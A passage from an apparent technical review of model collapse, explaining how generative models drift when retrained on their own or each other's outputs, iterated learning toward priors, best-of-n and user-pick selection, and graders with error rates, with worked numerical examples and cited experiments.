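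The bound also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, meaning that changing one example in the original real data has little effect on the output of later generations. They prove this property for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in a simplified setting where the model learns from examples in its prompt. The drift term is least useful for long texts, where the TV between whole outputs can be close to 1 and the term then shows only that the loss cannot exceed its maximum.

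An earlier result concerns whether retraining converges at all. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose own experiments follow below, Bertrand and colleagues showed in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (2024) that mixing prevents collapse under two conditions. The first model has to fit the real data well enough, and the share of real data has to be large enough. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend this kind of condition to many models that train on each other's output. For a single model, their factor can be written as

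w × J / [γ + w × (γ − Rε)]

The loop returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance if this factor is below 1 and γ exceeds Rε. The weight of generated data relative to real data is w, γ is the curvature of the loss on real data, and J measures how strongly a change in the model alters its next update through the generated data. The gap between the model's outputs and the real data is ε, and R is the rate at which the curvature can change with that gap. In the one-number model, J equals γ and ε is zero, so the factor is w/(1 + w), which equals 1 − f, and any amount of real data makes the loop stable. If J still equals γ but the model fits so badly that Rε is half of γ, w has to stay below 2, so at least a third of the data must be real.

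With several models, stability also depends on which models train on which outputs, because a disturbance can pass around a cycle of models and come back larger. Even in a stable network, the models become more alike. Suppose two models have real data with means 0 and 10, and each takes 10% of its training data from its own real source and the rest from the other model. Their means settle at 4.74 and 5.26. Neither model has collapsed, but the gap between their means is only 0.52, compared with 10 in the real data. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the differences that remain, and their experiments on simple two-dimensional data and small images agreed with their analysis. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) argues that models often train on each other's outputs unintentionally, through the data that developers collect.

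### The experiments

Much of this work starts from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They used the replace rule, training each generation on a fixed number of samples from the previous one, and the tail of the original distribution disappeared over the rounds. Suresh and colleagues report that the effect appeared in mixtures of normal distributions, language models and variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress images and generate new ones from the compressed form.

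Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops for image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024). One used only generated images, another added generated images to a fixed real dataset, and the third combined generated images with new real ones in every round. They concluded that a fixed real dataset only delays the decline. In almost all of their experiments, the generated images came only from the most recent model.

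Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of the accumulate rule in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch, either on the new dataset alone or on all the datasets so far. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, in nats per token.

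| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a choice among about 6 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.91 to a choice among about 18. The loss fell slightly under accumulation, but those models also trained for more steps because their datasets were larger. To check whether dataset size explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let the generated dataset grow at the same rate. The small GPT-2 model then reached a loss of 2.18 in round 4, which was better than with plain replacement but worse than at the start. The one-number model predicts this ordering of the three methods.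 Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove the same growth laws for linear regression, with v/N replaced by a term that depends on the number of input dimensions.

The row for temperature 0.3 shows how much the sampling method matters. Sampling at this temperature raises each next-token probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales, which favours tokens that were already likely. With this sampling, the three-answer policy would go from 70% to 95% on A in one round, and C would fall below one in a million, even with unlimited samples. This loss is systematic, unlike the random walk at temperature 1. Even at this temperature, accumulation kept the language model stable because the original stories stayed in the training set.

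The results were weaker for photographs of faces, where accumulation slowed the decline of variational autoencoders but did not stop it. The models still produced faces that differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. The models could still represent these details, since they reproduced glasses and hats accurately when Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave them real photographs to reconstruct, but they rarely generated them.

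In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained each model only on the previous model's images and measured how far each new image was from the nearest one in its training set. This distance fell almost exponentially over the rounds, and faster for smaller datasets. When they started with 32,768 small photographs, the first models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training data. When they started with 1,024 images, the model copied from the first round.

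The estimated entropy of the training images fell at the same time, and its correlation with the logarithm of the distance was 0.91. Part of this correlation may come from the measurement method, since Shi and colleagues also estimated entropy from distances between neighbouring images. Choosing training images to keep entropy high slowed the shift to copying and improved image quality, which supports their explanation.

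*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested code generation with four existing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, each model generated programs for a fixed pool of prompts, then was fine-tuned for 3,000 steps on 5,000 of those programs and used in the next round. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests, when the generated programs were not filtered.

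| Model | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% |

The model with the highest starting score had the lowest final score. Filtering changed how far scores fell, but every filtered run that Song and colleagues report still ended below its starting score. Some of the decline may come from repeated fine-tuning on a few thousand programs, which could harm a model regardless of who wrote them.

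### How serious is collapse?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when datasets are large and the learner is close to optimal. Shi and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) and Kazdan and colleagues (2024) similarly consider the loss of variance too slow to be a practical concern in most cases. By contrast, Xie and Hu write that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little new real data, that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible.

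These claims often rely on different definitions of "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four in the literature: error that grows without limit, convergence on one or a few kinds of output, convergence on a uniform distribution, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. They use the first, so they don't count a loop with bounded error as collapse, even if its models end up worse than the original.

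Accumulation fails by the stricter standard of matching the same amount of real data. After 100 rounds, the model's error variance is 1.63 v/N with accumulated generated data, whereas it would be 0.01 v/N with 100 batches of real data. This is closer to the concern of Dohmatob and colleagues in *A Tale of Tails* (2024), who studied scaling laws, which relate error to the amount of training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise that paper's result as showing that no amount of purely synthetic data can restore the scaling that real data would give.

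Shi and colleagues also credit Dohmatob and colleagues with finding that performance can suffer even when only a small fraction of the data is synthetic. In the one-number model, this can happen if the synthetic data have a systematic error. Suppose 1% of the samples come from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. The estimate is then biased by 1% of a standard deviation, however large the dataset. This bias contributes as much squared error as random sampling does with 10,000 samples, so enlarging the dataset much beyond that size, with the same mixture, helps little. The error is small, but it can arise without many rounds of retraining.

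The two sides also disagree about which set-ups are realistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that most earlier experiments discarded all the old data each round, whereas training sets in practice have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They also reinterpret a graph from Alemohammad and colleagues, in which generated images accumulated alongside a fixed real dataset, and argue that the error levels off instead of continuing to rise. An experiment by Martínez and colleagues (2023) is harder to reconcile with their view, because an image model got worse quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this seems to happen only when each round adds twice as much generated data as all the data collected so far. At that rate, real data make up less than half a percent of the total after five rounds.

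The slow rates in the theory apply to sampling noise, and the experiments show faster declines than sampling noise can explain. In classical statistics, if a model fits its data as well as possible, sampling noise adds a loss of about the number of parameters divided by twice the number of samples. For the smallest TinyStories model, this is roughly 0.01 nats per token in each round, but its loss rose by an average of 0.12 per round under replacement. A model that only copied the frequencies in its samples would, on average, keep the same probability of writing a correct program, but all four code models got worse. Errors in the same direction every round would explain both results.

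## Iterated learning and the learner's own biases

A learner's prior expectations can bring back an answer that is missing from its data. Suppose a learner starts out treating every possible policy over A, B and C as equally likely. After seeing 100 answers, it should estimate the probability of an answer that appeared c times as (c + 1)/103, so C gets about 1% even if it never appeared. Now let each learner in a chain train on 100 answers from the one before, starting from π_0. The average probability of C rises from 0.01 to 0.09 after ten rounds and 0.32 after 100, while that of A falls from its initial 0.70. Both approach one third. This movement comes from the expectations every learner started with, not from the original data or the rewards.

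Researchers call such a chain iterated learning, which Simon Kirby introduced in 2001 as a model of how languages change. Each learner hears some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces utterances for the next learner. One aim was to explain why human languages are compositional, that is, why the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts. As Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) explain in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, compositional languages emerge from unstructured ones when each learner hears only a small sample, a limit linguists call the bottleneck. A learner can work out a compositional language from a few examples but has to hear every word of an unstructured one.

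### Why the chain converges to the prior

Kirby's results came from simulations with particular learning algorithms. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derived a general result for learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior, P(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis h before any data arrive. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior broadly, as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, including limits on memory. After data d, the learner's probabilities become the posterior:

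P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner samples one hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner.

Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability of each hypothesis equals its prior. The data from that learner then have the distribution P(d), and the probability that the next learner draws h is

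Σ_d P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible datasets under h add up to 1. So once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it stays there. The chain also converges to the prior from any start, provided it can get from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, so the first learner's data make no difference in the long run.

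Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to sample from the joint distribution of two quantities by drawing each in turn given the current value of the other. In iterated learning, the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Griffiths and Kalish could therefore apply known results about Gibbs samplers, including that the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically.

In the one-number model, the prior has the same effect as outside data. Let the prior be a normal distribution with variance v/10, which makes it as informative as ten samples, and let each learner receive 90 samples. The mean of its posterior is then 0.9 times the sample mean plus 0.1 times the prior mean. Each round removes 10% of the chain's remaining distance from the prior mean, which may be wrong, just as mixing in 10% real data removes 10% of the distance from the true mean.

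### A chain with two languages

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the theorem with two languages whose only word is "gavagai". Speakers of each language say it for some objects and stay silent for others. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects that come up, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior probability of language 1 is 0.6. Each learner observes one speaker's reaction to one object.

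| Observation | Chance if the speaker uses language 1 | Chance if the speaker uses language 2 | Posterior for language 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on which the languages agree | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Reaction that fits only language 1 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.966 |
| Reaction that fits only language 2 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.073 |

A learner taught by a speaker of language 2 adopts language 1 with probability 0.500 × 0.600 + 0.025 × 0.966 + 0.475 × 0.073, or 0.359. After a speaker of language 1, the probability is 0.761. If the chain starts with language 2, the next four learners adopt language 1 with probabilities 0.36, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.58. If it starts with language 1, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.61. Both sequences approach 0.6, and each round removes about 60% of the remaining distance.

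Giving each learner more data slows this convergence but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner observes ten reactions, the evidence usually identifies the speaker's language, so learners rarely adopt a different one. The chance of language 1 still approaches 0.6, but each round removes only 1.6% of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes about 44 rounds.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. With one observation, they adopt language 2 only after a reaction that fits language 2 alone. In each generation, the chain then switches from language 2 to language 1 with probability 0.525, and from language 1 to language 2 with probability 0.025. In the long run, language 1 has a share of 0.525/0.550, or 95%. The share is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so even a mild preference for language 1 makes it dominant. But choosing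 the most probable hypothesis doesn't always exaggerate a bias. If the languages disagreed about every object, each would have a share of 50% for any prior in that range.

Whether learners sample from the posterior or choose the most probable hypothesis also explains when the bottleneck matters. Griffiths and Kalish simulated chains with 4 compositional languages and 256 unstructured ones. When learners sampled from the posterior, compositional languages appeared about as often as their prior probability, however many examples each learner received. When learners chose the most probable language and the prior gave half its weight to compositional languages, only those languages appeared with one example per learner. With ten examples, unstructured languages also appeared briefly. Many of the earlier simulations used algorithms that amount to choosing the most probable hypothesis, which is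 consistent with the importance that work attached to the bottleneck.

### Human chains, and how a language can survive

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe an early human example from 1932. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to redraw a picture from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing. After 20 copies an owl had turned into a cat, but nobody had measured beforehand whether people had a bias towards cats.

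In a later experiment with 32 chains of nine students, each student learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each student's answers in a final test became the next student's training examples. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Earlier work had found that people learn rising lines most easily, and 28 of the 32 chains settled on a rising line within a few generations. Three settled on a falling line and one didn't settle. A prior with most of its weight on rising lines would produce this result, although 32 chains are too few to measure the prior precisely.

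The theorem assumes that every learner gets the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang drop this assumption and show that a language can survive indefinitely if the training sets grow slowly. Their proof bounds the chance that a learner switches language. With a finite set of languages, this bound falls exponentially with the number of examples, and in the two-language case each extra example reduces the bound by 28%. If learner t gets enough examples for its bound to be proportional to 1/t², the bounds for all learners add up to a finite total, which can be made as small as desired.

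For language 2 to persist forever with at least 99% probability, the bound requires 14 observations for the first learner, 28 for the tenth, 42 for the hundredth and 98 for the millionth. If every learner gets 14 observations, the chance of a switch never falls, so the chain eventually switches.

Such slow growth is enough only because the languages are distinct, so a learner that identifies the right one from a finite list passes on no error. When hypotheses can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, as in the one-number model, small errors remain and add up. For normally distributed data, Chazelle and Wang need training sets that grow slightly faster than linearly in t. This agrees with the one-number model, where linear growth was just short of enough when each new dataset replaced the last. If learners pick their teachers at random, growth slightly faster than the logarithm of t is enough.

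### Reading out a language model's prior

If a chain converges to the learner's prior, researchers can estimate the prior by running one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4. They told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. For each question they ran 100 chains of 12 steps. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so the procedure measures a bias without changing the model.

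In another task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's probability of heads. That estimate set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. The estimates moved towards 0 and 1, so GPT-4's prior in this task seems to favor heavily biased coins. Chains of human participants had shown the same pattern, but Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

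They also tested whether priors obtained in this way predict GPT-4's other answers. For questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on, the predictions of a Bayesian model with the measured prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the model with the measured prior made slightly larger errors. The method therefore recovers something about GPT-4's expectations, but these tests give only modest evidence that it recovers the prior GPT-4 actually uses.

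### Ten generations of self-training

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al., 2024) applied the theorem to language models that learn from their own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the result as showing that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the model's biases if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In Ren et al.'s experiments, the models learned from prompts, and their weights did not change.

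Guo and colleagues updated the weights of two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral, starting with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them.

Verb forms gave the clearest sign of a bias. The share of regular forms in English rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and similar shifts occurred in German and Turkish. By the third generation, regular forms such as "wringed" were replacing rare irregular ones such as "wrung", while the common irregular form "went" lasted much longer. Sampling error could remove "wrung" from the data, but replacing it with "wringed" requires a learner biased toward regular forms.

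In their main test, Guo and colleagues measured compositional structure by how closely differences in meaning between sentences matched differences in grammatical form. Human text scored 0.43. They based their prediction on experiments with chains of human learners. Vanmassenhove argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) that human transmission makes language more regular without making it less expressive. According to Guo and colleagues, Kirby and colleagues found in 2015 that this depends on the need to communicate, and that chains without this need produce degenerate languages that lose their structure.

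Guo and colleagues added a filter to imitate that need. A larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored each passage on whether the model could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage's statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary kept its meaning. They used only the highest-scoring 70% of passages for training.

| Generation | Llama 2, no filter | Llama 2, task filter | Mistral, no filter | Mistral, task filter |
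|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Without a filter, structure first increased and then fell below its starting level. Keeping a random 70% of Llama 2's passages gave a score of 0.33 at generation 10, so having fewer passages doesn't explain the filter's benefit. When Guo and colleagues replaced the judge with a model from a different family, the score was 0.47, which makes it less likely that the filter only favoured text resembling the judge's own.

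The early rise could reflect the removal of irregularities from the original text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started again from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 at generation 3 and then fell to 0.33. They take the rise as evidence against that explanation, but it is only 0.02, and the five runs of the main experiment differed by up to 0.04 at generation 10.

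They also interpret the similar final scores, 0.31 and 0.33, as convergence to a shared prior. The score in the main experiment was still falling by more than 0.02 per generation at the end, so ten generations are too few to show where it would settle. All these results come from one team, with five runs per condition and two small models that were already old in 2026.

### Does the theorem apply to self-training?

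Griffiths and Kalish's theorem is compatible with the rise and fall in Guo and colleagues' curve but doesn't predict it, so the curve doesn't confirm the theorem. In the two-language chain, the probability of each language moves steadily towards its prior. With many languages, a property can rise and then fall as the chain passes through intermediate languages. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Ren and colleagues' steady amplification doesn't predict the curve either, and suggest that training the weights explains the difference.

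More basically, convergence to the prior needn't make the text worse. The original Llama 2 had learned from a vast amount of human text. If that text determined its prior, and the chain sampled faithfully, the passages should have stayed fairly close to human writing. Part of the decline may come from how the models generated text. Guo and colleagues normally sampled at temperature 0.8 from only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. This rule would remove answer C in a single round.

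It also breaks the theorem's assumption that learners know how their data were produced. A Bayesian learner that knew about the missing tail would allow for it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats the passages as a complete sample. Temperature can't account for the whole decline, since the score still fell to 0.37 at temperature 1. Guo and colleagues describe the link to the theorem as a structural correspondence and leave open when fine-tuning approximates drawing from a posterior.

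The theorem also assumes a fresh learner with the same prior in every round. Chazelle and Wang point out that the human experiments fail if one person is the learner in every round, because that person remembers the earlier rounds. Guo and colleagues met this condition by restarting from the original model each round, which separates the effect of the data from drift in the weights. In much self-training, the weights carry over, so what the model learned in one round becomes part of its prior for the next.

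In the two-language example, suppose the first learner observes a single reaction that fits only language 2, which lowers its probability for language 1 to 0.073. In a chain of fresh learners, the effect of this observation wears off, and language 2 ends with a share of 40%. If the first learner instead keeps updating its own beliefs on data it generates, its expected belief stays the same from round to round, but each dataset moves its actual belief up or down until it is certain of one language. It ends up certain of language 2 in 92.7% of runs, so the observation has a permanent effect.

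Fine-tuning a network is not exact Bayesian updating, but the one-number model shows a similar contrast. Suppose each new estimate is 90% of the way from the starting model to the average of N new samples. If every round starts from the original model, the variance of the drift from that model levels off at 4.3 v/N. If each round starts from the latest model, the variance grows by 0.81 v/N every round, without limit, because the starting point moves with each update.

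## How selection by reward gives the drift a direction

In the loops described so far, sampling errors and the learner's biases moved the policy, regardless of the quality of its outputs. With a grader, each round trains on outputs that scored well, so the next round starts from a policy that produces more of them.

### Keeping only correct answers

The simplest grader either passes an answer or rejects it. Suppose it passes B and C in the three-answer example and rejects A, so that 30% of π_0's answers pass. A learner that copies the passing answers exactly then gives B a probability of 0.29/0.30, or 0.967, and C a probability of 0.01/0.30, or 0.033. Both probabilities have grown by the same factor, so B is still 29 times as common as C. In the next round every answer passes, the data have the same distribution as the policy, and the drift stops. The total drift is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats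 of reverse KL. With a starting pass rate of 1%, it would be 4.6 nats.

With finite samples, the random walk continues among the correct answers. If π_0 generates 100 answers, the chance that none of them is C is still 37%, because a filter can only remove answers. From the second round on, the filter has nothing left to reject, so the loop is plain retraining again and ends with a single answer, which is B in about 97% of runs and C in 3%. Accuracy stays at 100% throughout, so a developer who watches only accuracy won't notice that the other correct answer has disappeared.

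Real learners don't copy exactly either, and filtering did not stop the decline in Song and colleagues' code experiments.

### Best-of-n selection, repeated

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Unlike selection by a pass mark, it can keep favouring C over B after A has disappeared.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the distribution of the selected output in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample has a reward no higher than y's. The best of n samples has a reward no higher than y's only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. Under π_0, F is 0.70 for A, 0.99 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-4 therefore produces A with probability 0.70^4 = 0.24, B with probability 0.99^4 − 0.70^4 = 0.72, and C with probability 1 − 0.99^4 = 0.04.

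If the policy learns this distribution exactly, its new F is the old F to the power n, and another round raises that to the power n again. So k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k on the original policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this equivalence. The method trains a policy towards the best-of-2 distribution of an earlier copy, updates the copy, and repeats. In principle, ten rounds reach best-of-1,024.

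Five rounds at n = 4 get equally far. The table follows them in the three-answer example.

| Round | Equivalent n | A | B | C | Reverse KL from π_0 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.240 | 0.720 | 0.039 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.848 | 0.149 | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.000 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 2.14 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 4.08 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.60 | 5.93 |

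B gains share at first because it beats A, and loses share only once C is common enough to appear regularly among the four candidates.

The upper bound for an equivalent n is ln n − (n−1)/n. For each output, let u be the share of the original policy's samples that score no higher. If rewards never tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the original policy and has density n × u^(n−1) for best-of-n. The log-ratio of the best-of-n density to the original is ln n + (n−1) ln u. The average of ln u over best-of-n samples is −1/n, so the average log-ratio equals the bound.

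Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers used as the exact KL, is only an upper bound when the policy can draw the same output twice, even if every distinct output has a different reward. In the example, the KL can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, because C started at 0.01. Long texts almost never repeat, so for them the formula is nearly exact, and five rounds give a KL of about 5.9 nats from the starting policy. Each round's KL from the previous round is only 0.64 nats, and the five sum to 3.2, again much less than the total.

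The later rounds also improve the win rate against the original policy less. According to Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n beats a sample from that policy in at most n/(n+1) of comparisons. This limit is 80% after one round, 94% after two and 99.9% after five, while each of the last few rounds still adds almost 1.4 nats.

Best-of-n is also a reward tilt, as Sessa and colleagues point out. The density n × u^(n−1) equals n × exp((n−1) ln u), so the reward is ln u and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(n−1). Any rescaling of the original rewards that keeps their order gives the same policy. Since the logarithm is steepest near zero, the tilt mainly suppresses bad outputs. Moving from the bottom 1% to the median raises ln u by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by 0.7. The right-or-wrong filter is the limit of a tilt as β approaches zero.

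### Retraining on what people pick

Selection can happen without anyone planning it as training. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of one. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these enlarged pictures. A model that trains on them learns from users' choices, although its training data includes no rewards or rejected pictures.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. In their model, a user sees n samples and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns the distribution of picked samples exactly. As n grows, this approaches

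π_(k+1)(y) = π_k(y) × e^(r(y)) / E_k[e^r]

where E_k is the average over π_k. After k rounds the starting policy carries a factor of e^(k×r), which is a reward tilt with β = 1/k. So retraining on picked samples leads to the policy that RLHF would aim for with a KL penalty, and the penalty gets weaker with every round.

Users choose partly at random, so even unlimited candidates produce only one tilt per round. With n candidates, no output can become more than n times as likely in a round, so the change is smaller when n is small. In the three-answer example with unlimited candidates, C reaches 26% after five rounds and 83% after ten.

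The average of e^r rises in every round, and its variance sets the pace. With unlimited candidates, the new average is E_k[e^(2r)] / E_k[e^r], which equals the old average plus the variance divided by the old average. For any n, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

(n−1)/n × Var_k[e^r] / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The average can never exceed e^(r*), so the rises must have a finite total, and the variance must therefore go to zero. In the end all outputs have the same reward. If the starting model gave the top-scoring outputs some probability, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs, just as a filter that passed only them would have done in one round.

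The proofs assume a fixed reward with an upper limit, unlimited data, and a learner that can reproduce any distribution. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real model. The guarantee also applies to e^r, which gives high rewards more weight than r does.

**Mixing in reference data.** Now let a share f of each round's data come from the reference policy, which is also the starting point, and the rest from users' picks. Let R_k be the largest ratio of π_k to π_ref over all outputs. Picking multiplies any probability by at most n, so

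R_(k+1) ≤ f + (1 − f) × n × R_k

If the picked share 1 − f is below 1/n, the ratio never exceeds f / (1 − (1 − f)n), and the reverse KL from the reference never exceeds the logarithm of that bound. With four candidates, these bounds require picked data to make up less than a quarter of the total. At 20%, the KL limit is 1.39 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r stays above its value under the reference policy by at least a margin that depends on f, though this margin can be very small. If half of each round's data come from π_0 and users see unlimited candidates, the three-answer policy settles at 0.540, 0.345 and 0.115, only 0.20 nats from π_0. The average of e^r rises by 0.216, while the theorem guarantees a rise of only 0.005. The KL theorem doesn't apply here because the picked share is too large, but every answer keeps at least half its original probability,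 so the forward KL can't exceed ln 2.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. The class proportions also became steadily more unequal in another run, where the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. That reward seems neutral between classes, but the classifier is presumably more confident about some of them. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

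### Raters whose preferences follow the model

The reward in that theory never changes, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this effect to the loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. After each round, users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

The outcome can then depend on how fast people adapt. Suppose users in the three-answer example start out wanting only C. If their preferences move 1% of the way toward the answers they see each round, C becomes common within a few rounds and wins. If their preferences move all the way each round, users see mostly A after the first update, start to prefer it, and A wins.

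Without reference data, any single output can be a stable end point, where the model produces nothing else and users like that output best. Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. The proof requires it to start with more than 75% of the probability, but much less was enough in their CIFAR-10 experiment. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats took over. However, preferences in these runs moved only 1% of the way per round, so the result is mostly what would happen with fixed preferences.

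With enough reference data, the process has the same end point whatever the starting preferences. In the experiment, 90% real images kept the classes close to equal under both initial preferences. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because its condition becomes stricter as users choose more decisively. For the simulated users, the condition would hold only if picked data made up less than one part in ten billion of the mix. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants are worst-case.

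The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four classes at 8% or more. A reference set with equal shares of the classes failed when it supplied half of the data. A set chosen by their algorithm succeeded when it supplied a third, at a slightly higher total cost because it contained more of the expensive classes.

### Graders that make mistakes

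Automatic graders are often wrong. Unit tests miss errors in some programs, and a strict answer checker rejects correct solutions in an unexpected format. With an exact filter and random grading mistakes, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the pass rate of correct answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. If these rates are 90% and 30%, accuracy rises from 30% to 56%, 79% and 92% over three rounds. If the rates are 50% and 60%, accuracy falls from 30% to 6.5% after ten rounds.

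In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same boundary for GRPO. The direction of drift depends on Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, the average score of correct outputs minus that of wrong ones equals Youden's index divided by that standard deviation. Training therefore moves probability towards correct answers when the index is positive and away from them when it is negative, with no systematic movement at zero.

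To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems at the start. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 updates.

| Youden's index | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
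| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction matches the theory in every row. Rad and colleagues also predict that any positive index eventually leads to the same accuracy, only more slowly, but the runs were too short to show this.

In the two rows at 0.3, the grader that never fails a correct program did worse, although Rad and colleagues' long-run theory favours such graders. Their formula does fit the result early in training. At 12.8% accuracy, the grader that never passes a wrong program produces rewards with a much smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the push towards correct programs about 2.3 times as strong.

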